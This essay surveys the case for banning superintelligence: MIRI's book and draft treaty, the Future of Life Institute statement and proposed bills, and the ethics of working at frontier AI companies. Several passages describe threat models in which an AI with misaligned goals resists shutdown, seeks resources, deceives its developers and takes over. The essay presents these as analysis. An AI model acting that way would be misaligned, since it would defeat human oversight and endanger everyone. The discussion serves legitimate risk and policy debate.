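Eliezer Yudkowsky has argued for almost two decades that superintelligence would end human life. He founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and, with its president, Nate Soares, wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), the best-known argument for a ban. Ethics Unwrapped, a University of Texas project, quotes the book's thesis that if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like current techniques and understanding, "everyone, everywhere on Earth will die". The thesis gives no date and leaves open that people could one day build superintelligence safely by other means. MIRI's *The Problem* sets out much the same reasoning and adds that the institute's research leaders put the chance of extinction at more than 90 percent unless governments respond aggressively and soon.

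### From superintelligence to extinction

The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, a review by a writer who has debated Yudkowsky for years, finds three premises that the book defends at length and two that it mostly assumes. The best-defended premise is that a superintelligence could kill everyone. MIRI asks readers to imagine, as a minimum, a small nation of brilliant scientists who work around the clock at ten thousand times human speed, doing about two hundred years' worth of thinking each week. Experiments would slow them down, but they could use simulations and tiny, fast machines. The reviewer, a parent, readily accepts this premise and compares human plans for containing such a system to five-year-olds planning a cookie raid.

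The book mostly assumes that a superintelligence would have long-term goals. MIRI argues that solving problems over long periods is nearly the same as pursuing a goal, and that this doesn't require feelings. The chess program Stockfish has none, yet it looks for another way to win whatever its opponent does. An AI that could run a large engineering project would have to be just as persistent. The reviewer thinks most of the intelligent disagreement with the book is about this assumption, because many people imagine a much better ChatGPT that answers questions brilliantly and has no other aims. Such a system may be possible, but companies are also trying to build AI "employees" that act on their own, so the safer design would only help if companies stuck to it.

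Yudkowsky and Soares then argue that the goals would almost surely be the wrong ones. Engineers don't write a model's goals directly but run an automatic process that adjusts its internal numbers until its behavior scores well, and many different goals could produce the same good behavior. Similarly, natural selection favored people who passed on their genes, but it produced people who crave junk food and use contraception. The analogy is imperfect because developers, unlike evolution, can look for unwanted goals and train against them. MIRI replies that this may only make such goals harder to detect, and that good behavior from an AI with no chance of seizing power is weak evidence of how an AI with that chance would behave. The reviewer was unsure both before and after reading the book whether developers could shape an AI's goals well enough.

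An AI with the wrong goals could kill people without any malice. Almost any goal is easier to achieve with more resources and without interference, so an AI would seek resources and try to stop people from switching it off or building a rival. This tendency is called instrumental convergence. A superintelligence that was indifferent to people could use up or ruin the air, water, food and tolerable climate they need to survive.

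The book also argues that every existing plan for preventing this would fail. One prominent plan is to have AI do the alignment research. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty by four MIRI researchers, argues that early systems may be too weak to solve the problem and stronger ones too dangerous to trust with it. MIRI doubts that a well-funded crash program of human experts would do better, because too few people can tell a sound proposal from a lethal one. It thinks the work could easily take several generations of researchers.

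Yudkowsky and Soares's other assumption is that waiting for clearer warnings makes no sense. The Argument objects that researchers have learned a lot from catching today's AIs in clumsy deceptions, and that waiting is fatal only if a company might accidentally build superintelligence overnight. In Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, Scott Alexander, a blogger who puts his p(doom) below 25 percent, similarly complains that the book's takeover story depends on an invented technique that suddenly makes one system far smarter. He expects many competing AIs to improve over years. Gradual progress would give developers more failures to learn from. MIRI's worry about the first system that really could take over would remain, but that system would be more like its predecessors, so their behavior would be better evidence of how it would act.

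### Why a few percent may be enough

Extinction follows only if superintelligence would pursue long-term goals, those goals would be wrong, it could kill everyone, and the safety plans would fail. To be more than 90 percent sure of extinction, a person needs to be more than 97 percent sure of each premise on average, given the ones before. That is a lot of confidence to have about a technology nobody has built, so it is reasonable to object that the book's title is too certain. But a person who gives each premise a 50 percent chance, given the ones before, still gets about a 6 percent chance of extinction.

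The modest argument for stopping is that building superintelligence carries at least a few percent risk of killing everyone, nobody knows how to reduce that risk, and people can choose to wait until somebody does. *An International Agreement* argues that even a 10 percent chance of extinction is unacceptable, because the nuclear industry and other fields take stringent precautions against risks hundreds of times less likely that would kill millions of times fewer people. The book's reviewer in *The Argument* rejects or doubts roughly half of it and still concludes that nobody should be building superintelligence, reasoning that engineers who thought a plane had an even chance of crashing would ground it before running their tests.

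The case for stopping depends mostly on the claim that nobody knows how to reduce the risk. If researchers could halve it every year by studying slightly better models, continuing with care might be wiser than a ban. Bengio's *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* calls it indisputable that nobody currently knows how to make such an AI behave as its developers intend. That could be true even if researchers are making steady progress toward learning how, which is what more moderate people in AI safety hope for.

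Alexander thinks it is hard to assign probabilities that leave less than a 5 to 10 percent chance of the full nightmare scenario within a decade. But he notes that people hear many warnings that would change everything if true, such as those about falling sperm counts or dying insects, and mostly wait for better evidence. Acting on all of them would have meant dozens of upheavals over disasters that never came. Some governments did act on fears of overpopulation, and sterilized millions of people by force. Yet waiting for better evidence also left countries unprepared for COVID-19 when it was still confined to China.

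So a few percent is not enough by itself, and advocates of stopping have to explain why AI deserves an exception. Alexander argues that a superintelligence could outmaneuver any response, so people must act before it exists. Prevention also demands something different here, because overpopulation came from billions of people having children, while superintelligence would come from a few organizations deliberately carrying out an expensive project.

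### Why people build it anyway

If superintelligence would kill its makers too, it is odd that anyone is trying to make it. Yudkowsky and Soares offer several explanations in *Making Sense of the Death Race*, an essay on If Anyone Builds It, their book's companion website. The cynical one is that each engineer gets pay and status for work that barely changes the outcome, so no one feels responsible. Elon Musk, who warned about AI for years before starting xAI, said in 2025 that "it's happening whether I do it or not" and that he would rather take part than watch.

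Yudkowsky and Soares think this explanation is overused and put more weight on habit and half-belief. Bridge engineers aim for less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of serious structural failure over fifty years, whereas AI researchers casually discuss double-digit percentage chances of catastrophe. Other professions have also grown used to needless danger. Anesthesiologists accepted a steady death rate for decades, then cut it by a factor of a hundred in the 1980s with simple monitoring standards. Yudkowsky and Soares also suspect that some executives repeat the arguments for extinction without really expecting their friends and children to die. People who took the problem seriously enough in 2015 did not found AI companies, so the founders were mostly those who had persuaded themselves it would be fine.

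Much of this is guesswork, as the essay admits. It also doesn't show that the optimists are wrong, because people can have bad motives for a true belief. Skeptics can explain concern about AI risk the same way. Alexander imagines one telling him that he took up the cause because everyone in their twenties needs a crusade. The psychology still helps answer the argument that the danger can't be real because, if it were, the people closest to it would have stopped.

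AI builders most often justify their work by saying that someone else will do it if they don't. MIRI accepts much of this argument, saying that a cautious project that halts does nothing to prevent incautious ones from going ahead. Suppose five companies are racing and the risk is 20 percent as long as any of them continues. Each can truthfully say that its own departure would not change the risk, but if all five left, the risk would be gone. The argument is therefore a reason to get all five to stop, and it does little to justify what they are doing together.

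If Anyone Builds It applies this to the claim that China will build superintelligence if America doesn't. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that OpenAI's founders did not give this reason at the start, and that the claim fits poorly with China's public stance as of mid-2025. The founders' motives have no bearing on whether the claim is true now. A better point is that anyone who thought both outcomes horrible would at least bring up a treaty. Some employees pass that test. A safety researcher at OpenAI and a software engineer at Google DeepMind publicly endorsed a bill to ban superintelligence in September 2026, according to ABC News' *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI* (2026). They can consistently say that others would do their jobs if they left, because they are also trying to stop the others.

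### Proposals for a ban

MIRI's draft treaty would begin with the United States and China and then bring in other countries. It would forbid members to develop superintelligence and limit the number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI. Developers could train freely up to 10<sup>22</sup> operations, would need approval and monitoring above that, and could not go beyond 10<sup>24</sup>. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, took more than 10<sup>25</sup>. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) adds a stricter limit of 10<sup>23</sup> on further training of existing models. Anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 AI chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep the hardware in a monitored facility.

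The most unusual part of the proposal is a ban on some research. *An International Agreement* uses an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of ability about threefold each year. At that rate, a model that needs ten times the permitted computation today would fit under the limit in about two years, and a home computer would eventually be enough for a dangerous model. The four researchers say restricting research is normally a bad idea, but they see no other way to make the limit last.

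Members could respond to violations with sanctions and, as a last resort, with targeted cyber or military attacks on facilities developing superintelligence. A country could withdraw with twelve months' notice, during which the others could make sure it didn't keep the means to build superintelligence. People could go on using existing AI and developing specialized systems, such as those for medical diagnosis and self-driving cars. Alexander has little doubt that the major powers could run such a regime once they agreed to it, but he wishes the book had said more about how to get them to agree.

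The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, made a much less detailed proposal in October 2025. Its *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a prohibition that governments would lift only once there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers will build superintelligence safely and keep it under control, and once the public strongly supports building it. The statement has more than 71,000 signatures. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* counts five Nobel laureates among the signers, along with the two most cited scientists of all time, religious leaders, and politicians from the left and the right. According to thezvi's *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, the organizers' own polling found that 64 percent agreed with the proposal and 5 percent supported the status quo.

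Legislators have started to take up the idea. The American bill, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would go further than the statement by prohibiting superintelligence permanently, with up to 20 years in prison for some violations. ABC News considers it unlikely to pass in a Republican Congress. The bill's definition covers any system that exceeds human cognitive ability or could plan and carry out humanity's destruction or disempowerment. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the traits they want to ban. A ban has to set its threshold somewhere below superintelligence, and any such threshold will also prohibit some systems that would never have hurt anyone. In Britain, more than 70 MPs and peers asked Andy Burnham's government to support a similar bill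 from Alex Sobel, but the government said it was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*).

### Disagreement as a reason to wait

Under the Future of Life Institute's condition, expert disagreement keeps the prohibition in place, whereas makers of other products can often keep selling them while scientists argue about whether they are dangerous. Even if Yann LeCun were right that superintelligence will be safe, he would have to persuade most of his colleagues before anyone could build it. He would be far from doing so, since 38 percent of the researchers in AI Impacts' 2023 survey gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10 percent chance.

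The broad consensus that the statement requires does not have to be unanimous, so a few dissenters could not veto superintelligence by refusing to be persuaded. Scientists reached a consensus that smoking causes lung cancer even though Ronald Fisher, a founder of modern statistics, disputed it. But a large minority could block superintelligence for as long as it liked, and some of its members might never change their minds. Roman Yampolskiy, for example, thinks permanent control is impossible, so only a safety result that overturned that view would satisfy him. The statement also doesn't specify which scientists count, how many must agree, or who decides whether enough of them do.

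Bengio replies that there is a compelling basic case for danger and that the stakes are enormous, so people should have very strong evidence before concluding that there is nothing to worry about. This would put the burden of proof on those who want to proceed, much as a drug company has to show that its product is safe before selling it. Unlike extinction, a mistaken halt can also be reversed when better evidence arrives.

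There is good reason to make developers do the persuading, but only when there is already a serious case for danger. Otherwise any frightening story could stop any technology. For AI, the case comes partly from the developers themselves, several of whose leaders have said that AI could cause extinction, and from a large share of the field. A critic who thinks all of them are confused will not accept that developers bear this burden, but has to explain why so many informed people make the same mistake.

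The burden-of-proof argument does not justify a test that nobody could pass, though, and MIRI's own reasoning comes close to requiring one. If good behavior from weaker systems reveals little about a superintelligence, and the only real test could kill everyone, it is hard to see what evidence could produce a consensus. *An International Agreement* gives a partial answer by listing possible conditions for ending the halt, such as a research field with a years-long record of solving alignment problems, agreement that the methods work, and a single, globally monitored project to build the system. Researchers could meet these conditions without first building a superintelligence, and dissenters would know in advance what was meant to convince them. Under the treaty, governments would hold the formal veto anyway, because the United States and China would both have to approve any fundamental change.

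The statement requires public support as well as expert agreement because experts can't consent on behalf of everyone exposed to the risk. Even if every scientist agreed that the risk was down to 1 percent, that would not mean the public had accepted it.

### Lost benefits and rival countries

A ban would delay whatever good superintelligence could do, including cures for people who are ill now. Bengio answers that a quick doubling of life expectancy is not worth much if it comes with a risk of everyone dying, and that it may be wise to "find the cure for cancer a bit later". This reply is persuasive for a delay of a few years, but less so for MIRI's treaty, which could last for decades, because many people alive today would die waiting. The treaty's exemptions for specialized medical AI would reduce this loss by an unknown amount. *An International Agreement* concedes that a pause of about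 five years might reduce the risk substantially, but argues for a longer one because nobody knows how hard alignment will be. Neither Bengio nor MIRI settles how many years of lost benefits a given reduction in risk is worth.

The treaty would have other drawbacks, some of which the four researchers list themselves. Governments could abuse the powers it would give them over chips and researchers. The four reply that without a treaty, one to ten people might control a successfully aligned superintelligence, and that this would be a greater danger to freedom.

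They also accept that a halt in one country would give another the lead. In 2025 they estimated that the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months if the United States paused alone. They therefore propose a global halt and count the loss of America's lead as one of its drawbacks. MIRI goes further and argues that the lead is worthless, because whoever builds a superintelligence with present methods will not control it.

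That answer is weaker for people who are less confident that superintelligence would kill everyone. An official who is 90 percent sure it would has almost nothing to gain by winning the race. One who puts the risk at 10 percent sees a 90 percent chance that the winner survives, perhaps with a permanent advantage over every rival, and may fear losing the race more than extinction. The modest argument persuades more people that superintelligence is too dangerous to build, but it gives each country much less reason to stop on its own. Stopping therefore depends more on a treaty under the modest argument than under the strong one, and people who accept the modest argument still have to decide what to do while there is no treaty.

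## The case for taking part while concerned

Some people accept much of the case for stopping and still join the companies they want governments to restrain. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher by training, worked for almost seven years at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy before moving to Anthropic in November 2025 to help design Claude's character. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025), he gives AI a double-digit percentage chance of destroying humanity's future. He thinks no developer has an adequate plan for building superintelligence, and that a wiser and better coordinated world would not let any company try yet. In his view, even the medical and economic benefits don't currently justify the risk. The only viable reason he sees for trying to build superintelligence is that someone else may build it anyway.

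People can use that reason to excuse almost anything unless they also ask what difference their taking part makes. Anthropic and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, have published several attempts to answer that question.

### What developers hope to gain at the frontier

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) says safety research is a major reason the company exists. It argues that some dangers may appear only in systems close to human ability, and that some safety methods, such as training a model to follow a written set of principles, work only on large models. If large models turn out to be very dangerous, proving it will also require large models. Paying to use another company's model is not enough, because researchers also have to train models and examine their internal workings. Anthropic acknowledged that this research could speed up the technology it feared. It trained the first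 Claude in spring 2022 but did not release it to the public until the gap between Claude and publicly available models had narrowed.

All this is a good reason to build AI only if others would build it anyway. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, a January 2026 essay, Amodei argues that they would. He says the recipe for powerful AI is so simple that if one company does not build it, "others will do so nearly as fast", and that if every company in the democracies held back, authoritarian states would carry on. He would prefer to gain time by denying those states advanced chips, which would give democracies a lead of a few years. They could use part of that lead to build AI more carefully.

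A developer at the frontier can also influence the others. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls this a "race to the top". For example, when a recruit chooses Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks the recruit to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few such messages, he says, those companies become much more interested in the practice. He claims that Anthropic can in this way reduce the overall risk "compared to what it would be if we didn't exist".

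The influence extends to law. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei says that Anthropic helped pass laws in California, New York and Illinois that require developers to disclose their safety procedures. He now wants compulsory outside testing of the most powerful models and a government power to block their release. He says politicians became more willing to act after Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, showed how much frontier AI could do in cyberattacks. This benefit is awkward to claim, because Anthropic produced the evidence of danger by building the dangerous system. The influence also has limits. In January Amodei complained that American policymakers had largely rejected even chip controls and modest regulation, and Carlsmith suspects that he himself would have pushed harder for regulation than his new employer did.

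The last hoped-for gain is to be in the lead when AI first becomes capable of taking over, because the leading company's precautions may then decide whether anyone survives. Amodei says that a leading company can also do more to get its rivals to raise their standards, but he concedes that "being ahead also accelerates the field".

The software researcher Andy Matuschak found the 2023 rationale unpersuasive. In *Anthropic*, his notes on the document, he objects that it never discusses the incentives that would push the company and its staff to go faster, or explains why other developers would pay attention to the company's safety work. The race to the top answers the second objection, at least in outline. The first is harder to answer, because a company that needs to be near the front to do good will find safety reasons for whatever keeps it there. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz has a related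 complaint about Amodei's optimism. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), he says that Amodei asserts, but doesn't really argue, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

### The marginal effect as a formula

A little algebra shows what the case depends on. Let *R* be the risk of extinction if the developer stays out, over some fixed period. If it takes part, it adds *a* to the risk by speeding up the race. It has a probability *q* of leading at the critical time, and if it leads, it removes *g* from the risk by being more careful than whoever would have led instead. The risk with the developer in the race is then

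*R* + *a* − *qg*.

On survival alone, taking part is the better choice when *a* is less than *qg*.

Suppose *R* is 20 percent, and the company has a 30 percent chance of leading and would cut the risk by 10 percentage points if it led. The expected reduction is 3 points. If the company adds 2 points by speeding up the race, the risk is 19 percent, and joining makes everyone slightly safer. If it adds 4 points, the risk is 21 percent, and the company should have stayed out unless it has some other aim that justifies the extra danger. These numbers are invented, and the limited evidence about the real ones comes from the companies' track records.

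*R* appears on both sides of the comparison and cancels out, so a developer who puts the risk at 60 percent should make the same choice as one who puts it at 20 percent, given the same values of *a*, *q* and *g*. To show that either is inconsistent, a critic has to dispute those values. The critic could argue that the company speeds up its rivals more than it admits, is unlikely to lead, or would behave much like anyone else once it was ahead.

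The formula is a little unfair to Anthropic because some of the claimed benefits don't require leading. Other companies can use published safety research whoever is ahead, and Amodei says the race to the top works to some extent for a company that is behind. The simplest correction is to subtract such benefits from *a*. A company that adds 4 points of risk through competition and removes 2 by publishing its research has a net *a* of 2, which puts it back at 19 percent.

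The case also depends on what "staying out" means. Carlsmith says he feels worse about the AI landscape when he imagines it without Anthropic. In a footnote he adds that anyone who tries this thought experiment should also imagine what Anthropic's staff would be doing instead. *R* may be high if they would be scattered among its competitors, but a good deal lower if they would be working for governments, universities and independent safety groups, in which case the company has more to make up for.

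### When the size of the risk matters after all

*R* cancels only if *a* and *g* stay the same when *R* changes, and often they won't. For one thing, a developer cannot remove more risk than exists. If the total risk is only 2 percent, a 0.3 chance of leading can reduce it by at most 0.6 percentage points on average, and even a slight acceleration would outweigh that.

At the other end, the risk may be high because nobody can reduce it. If MIRI is right that no winner of the race could control what it had built, even a careful company has a *g* close to zero, and any acceleration would make taking part a mistake. A person who shares MIRI's reasons for pessimism can't use the marginal argument, although someone equally pessimistic for other reasons might.

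Even two people with the same *R* can need opposite policies. One developer might see a 20 percent chance that alignment is impossible with current methods, in which case everyone dies, and think that otherwise all will be well. Another might think alignment is possible but see a 20 percent chance that a careless company will get it wrong. Both would report a risk of 20 percent. The first can remove almost none of that risk by leading, so if joining adds 2 points, the total rises to 22 percent. The second might remove 16 of the 20 points by leading, so joining lowers the total to 17.2 percent. Surveys that record only the probability of catastrophe can't distinguish these two people.

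Anthropic recognizes much of this in its 2023 document, which describes optimistic scenarios, in which existing methods are largely sufficient; intermediate ones, in which a major scientific effort can avert catastrophe; and pessimistic ones, in which safety is essentially unsolvable. The company expects its work to matter most in the intermediate scenarios. In the pessimistic ones, its role would be to collect evidence that safety methods cannot work and to "sound the alarm" so that the world stops. But Anthropic acknowledges that the worst scenarios may look like the best ones until very powerful systems exist. A company could therefore believe that it had a large *g* until it discovered that it had none.

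The downside of going faster also depends on what people would do with more time. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, his September call to slow down, Amodei (2026) says that a pause made little sense in 2023 because the models of that time could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone in a sophisticated way. He compares studying their alignment to learning about human psychology from bacteria. He thinks today's models are worth studying, and that an extra year or two spent on alignment could "greatly reduce the risk".

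If he is right, acceleration now adds a lot of risk. Suppose two more years would cut the risk from 20 percent to 10, with each month counting equally. Each month lost then adds about 0.4 points of risk, and a company that brings the critical moment forward by five months adds roughly 2 points. In the example above, about seven months of acceleration would cancel the company's expected benefit of 3 points. So the stronger the case for slowing down, the less acceleration a concerned developer can justify.

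A developer also cannot choose the other quantities separately. To raise its chance of leading from 0.3 to 0.5, it would have to build faster, which pushes its rivals to do the same. If *g* is 10 points, the higher chance of leading adds 2 points, so the attempt leaves the company worse off if the extra acceleration subtracts more than 2.

In a passage quoted in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), Amodei says that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. This supports his claim that the others would hardly slow down if one company left. But it also means that the leader has only a few months to spend on care before somebody catches up. At 0.4 points a month, a three-month lead is worth a little over 1 point, far short of 10. The remaining 9 points would have to come from something other than delay. Amodei hopes, for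 example, that well-built AIs will help to defend people against badly built ones. That may happen, but it is more speculative than extra time, and people who doubt it should use a much smaller *g*.

### Campaigning for a halt instead

The developer's third option is to stay out and campaign for a halt. Suppose the campaign has a 10 percent chance of success, and success would cut the risk from 20 percent to 2. The expected risk is then 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 20, or 18.2 percent, which is lower than the risk if the developer takes part, even when taking part helps.

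| Choice | Expected risk |
|---|---|
| Stay out and do nothing else | 20% |
| Take part, adding 4 points by acceleration | 21% |
| Take part, adding 2 points by acceleration | 19% |
| Stay out and campaign for a halt | 18.2% |
| Take part, adding 2 points, and campaign equally well | 17.3% |

A long-shot campaign for a halt needs only a 1 in 18 chance of success, about 5.6 percent, to match the better version of taking part, because a halt would remove 18 points of risk and joining removes 1. Developers therefore have to show that joining beats campaigning as well as doing nothing, but their published arguments often compare it only with doing nothing.

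Amodei considers the chance negligible. In November he again called a halt "both infeasible and undesirable", though he added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, disagrees in *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026). He would pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that the United States is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. He would resume only if China seemed determined to race regardless, and then as slowly as possible without losing. Neither man gives a probability of success, but their estimates wouldn't have to differ much to lead to opposite choices, since someone who puts it at 3 percent should prefer the useful version of taking part and someone who puts it at 8 percent should prefer the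 campaign.

The last row of the table shows why a concerned developer might refuse to choose between taking part and campaigning. If a company can campaign as well while taking part as it could from outside, it should do both. Carlsmith thinks AI companies are well placed to promote restraint, because they can share credible evidence of danger and support regulation. On these numbers, doing both beats campaigning from outside as long as taking part doesn't push the chance of a halt below about 4.7 percent.

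An AI company has investors who want growth, and people may suspect that its warnings are advertising. A chief executive who tells governments that stopping is untenable may also make them less likely to try. Someone who counts a company's influence on policy as a benefit of taking part can hardly treat the political obstacles to a halt as fixed.

Unlike outside campaigners, a company at the frontier can publicly stop building AI. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy and later joined Anthropic, discussed when he would do this in an interview with Rob Wiblin of the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours. A reader quotes his answer in a comment on Carlsmith's post. Speaking for himself, Karnofsky said no particular level of AI ability would decide it for him. If an AI could do unlimited harm and showed concrete signs of wanting to, he would want no further part in building it. If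 nobody could tell whether it was malign, he would ask what a pause could accomplish. Announcing one might persuade governments and rivals to act, or they might laugh and carry on.

That question is sensible for someone who cares about total risk, but it makes the promise to stop hard to rely on. The people deciding would be in the middle of a race with enormous sums at stake, and they could nearly always find reasons to doubt that anyone would follow them. Carlsmith expects that a time may come when Anthropic ought to drop out on its own, and says he wishes he were more confident that it would.

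### Every rival can say the same

Any company that believes it is more responsible than its rivals can make the marginal argument. OpenAI's founders worried about what Google would do with powerful AI. Some of OpenAI's staff later left to start Anthropic. Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, went on to start xAI. Each new company could say that the race was happening anyway and would go better with a more responsible competitor, but each also added to the competition the others faced.

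Suppose five companies use the numbers from the example. Each thinks it adds 2 points of risk, has a 0.3 chance of leading, and would remove 10 points if it led. Each concludes that taking part lowers the risk by 1 point overall. But only one company can lead, so their chances can't add up to 1.5. If their true chances add up to 1, the five together add 10 points and can expect to remove 10, so their participation leaves the expected risk unchanged.

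Even that is generous, because *g* measures how much safer the world is with this company in front than with whichever company would otherwise have been there. Five equally careful companies would each have a *g* of zero, however careful they were, and together they would have raised the risk from 20 percent to 30. The five can't all have a large *g*, because each would have to be much more careful than the others.

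If four companies are reckless and a fifth is careful, the fifth may still be right to join, even though all five give the same justification. But because the reckless companies give it too, the justification isn't evidence that a company is careful. An outsider has to ask what makes a particular company different, and should discount the company's own opinion, since hardly anyone founds a company believing it will be less responsible than its competitors.

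A moral version of the point is that a developer should act as it would want every developer to act, and every developer should stop. Carlsmith replies that this would make sense if all the others reasoned the same way. He thinks some of them would charge ahead whatever anyone else did, so one company's restraint is not evidence that they will hold back. His reply is weaker when applied to companies whose leaders describe the danger in similar terms, and concerned companies should still look for an agreement among themselves even if others are reckless.

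### One employee's difference

An individual who joins a company of several thousand people has much less effect than the company does. Her effect may also be smaller than her job description suggests, because somebody else would probably take the job if she turned it down. This is called replaceability, and it means she should compare what would happen if she took the job with what would happen if the next candidate did.

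80,000 Hours did much to popularize the idea. One of its founders, the philosopher William MacAskill, argued in *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference* (2014) that a person might do more good by taking a lucrative job in a morally dubious industry and donating the money than by working for a charity. He reasoned that most of the harm would have happened anyway, but whoever took the job instead would probably not have donated. 80,000 Hours later warned readers not to rely too heavily on this argument, because when one more able person is willing to do a kind of work, employers usually end up with somewhat more of it. The effect is larger where talent is scarce, as it is at the top of AI research. The organization has advised people considering jobs at frontier AI companies to judge the particular role, and to be much warier of jobs that mainly make models more capable than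 of jobs in safety and security.

Replaceability is a weaker excuse than people suppose. If, nine times out of ten, a company would have filled a post with someone identical, the person who takes it is responsible for a tenth of the job's usual effect, both good and bad. An engineer can't discount his work on making models more powerful because others would have done it, and then claim full credit for the caution he brings to meetings. Replaceability shrinks the effect of a harmful job, but the job can only become useful if the employee does something a replacement would not.

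As a first approximation, Carlsmith says, a person who joins an organization strengthens whatever it is already doing, so it is usually bad to join one that does net harm. But a particular employee can push in another direction. He thinks Anthropic does more good than harm, though he is less sure than he would like to be, and he doesn't treat the question as decisive. He admires the safety work of people he knows at institutions he considers worse. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a critique posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, is more skeptical and advises would-be employees to treat Anthropic as an ordinary frontier company racing to improve its models, not as one that puts its mission first. Someone who followed that advice could still join, but she would have to justify the job by her own work rather than by the company's reputation.

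She would also have to watch her own judgment. Carlsmith lists several ways the job might distort his, including colleagues who mostly think alike, a stake in the company, and informal pressure about what to say in public. He arranged to write freely about everything except his work for Anthropic, which he needs the company's approval to discuss. After readers objected that someone who helps decide whether a model is safe shouldn't lose a fortune if the answer is no, he said he would accept the shares for now and keep thinking about it, partly because of what he could donate and partly because he wants the money for himself and his family. Being open about the conflict of interest doesn't remove it. Nobody can measure *a*, *q* or *g* precisely, and small errors in all three that suit her financial interest would be enough to make the calculation favor staying when it should favor leaving.

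### George the chemist, and the beans

A person might correctly calculate the consequences of an action and still do wrong by taking it. The philosopher Bernard Williams gave the best-known example in *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973), which he wrote with J. J. C. Smart. George has a doctorate in chemistry, poor health, small children and no job. An older colleague can get him a post in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons, which George opposes. The colleague says that the research will go on regardless, and that if George refuses, the job will go to a man without such scruples who will pursue the research with more zeal.

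If only consequences matter, George should obviously take the job. His family would be better off, and the weapons would be developed more slowly. Williams thought many people would wonder whether that was the right answer, and that even those who accepted it should not find it obvious. In his view, people are specially responsible for their own actions. If a theory tells George to drop his deepest commitments whenever other people's plans make that efficient, it treats him as a channel between their projects and the best outcome, and Williams argued that this destroys his integrity.

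One reply is that other people may suffer for George's integrity. If his refusal does bring a plague closer, its victims could fairly ask why his integrity mattered more than their lives. This reply seems right when refusing would certainly make a large difference, but George's only evidence that it would is the word of a man who wants to fill a vacancy. AI researchers also tend to hear about the more zealous people who would otherwise do the work from those hiring them.

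Another reply is that most AI researchers who are concerned about extinction risk are not much like George. He would be working to advance something he abhors. A researcher who tests models for deception is pursuing what she cares about, and might feel that she had betrayed it by staying away. Williams's objection applies better to an engineer who thinks nobody should build superintelligence but works on making models more capable. Carlsmith falls between these two cases. His job is to make Claude better behaved, but a better-behaved Claude is also a better product, and he believes that no private company should be able to impose such a risk on everyone alive.

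Jonathan Glover examined the colleague's reasoning more directly in *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975). He separated two thoughts that people confuse: that one's own contribution is too small to matter, and that somebody else would make it anyway. He answered the first with a story about a hundred bandits who raid a village of a hundred people at lunchtime. Each bandit takes one villager's bowl of a hundred beans, and feels guilty. The next time, each bandit takes a single bean from every bowl. No bandit has now made a noticeable difference to anyone, but the whole village still goes hungry. Glover concluded that contributing to a harm counts even when nobody could perceive the contribution.

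When the harm is human extinction, each person's share of it is large. If 5,000 employees contribute equally to a 2-percentage-point increase in the risk, each accounts for 0.0004 points, which in a world of eight billion people is 32,000 expected deaths. But the benefits have to be divided in the same way. If the company is also expected to reduce the risk by 3 points, each employee's share of that reduction is 48,000 lives, and the net effect is to save 16,000. Glover's story shows that employees can't excuse taking part by saying that one person is too insignificant to matter, but it doesn't refute the marginal argument.

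The second thought, that somebody else would do it, is harder to dismiss. Glover considered a principle from Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn's Nobel lecture, that a person may be unable to keep lies out of the world but can refuse to let them enter through him. Someone who lived by this would decline the job whatever the consequences. Glover worried that this can make the world worse in order to keep the refuser's record clean. He thought the better reasons for refusing were often side effects that people overlook. A refusal can encourage others to refuse, and someone who accepts may find the next compromise easier. Similarly, each prominent safety researcher who joins a frontier company makes it more respectable for the next one to join, which belongs in *a*. The researcher may also strengthen the company's safety culture, which belongs in *g*.

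The charge of complicity doesn't depend on whether the employee makes a difference. Christopher Kutz argued in *Complicity* (2000) that people are accountable for a wrong when they intentionally take part in it with others, even if it would have happened without them. He discussed the bomber crews who burned Dresden in 1945. The raids were so large that each crew made almost no difference to how much of the city burned, but it would be odd for each crew to conclude that it wasn't accountable. If building superintelligence wrongs the people it endangers, everyone who knowingly helps takes part in that wrong, including those whose presence makes it slightly less dangerous.

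Defenders can reply that taking part in a wrong is sometimes justified. A doctor who stays at a brutal prison to treat the inmates makes it look somewhat more respectable and helps it run, but many people would still want her to stay. For staying to be justified, she has to use her position to reduce the harm, refuse tasks that add to it, say what she sees when that could help, and leave if her work comes to serve only the prison. A safety researcher at an AI company can meet conditions like these more easily than an engineer whose main task is to make the next model stronger. Carlsmith has publicly stated some of his own conditions. He supports a well-designed global ban on superintelligence until people know far better how to build it safely, and says he will leave if he decides that joining was a mistake.

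## The case for preparing to slow down without deciding now

Joe Carlsmith would support a ban on superintelligence, but in July 2026 he also signed a more modest request, along with Evan Hubinger and more than a thousand other employees of frontier developers. They asked the US government to help build the means of slowing down, which nobody has at present, but they did not ask anyone to slow down.

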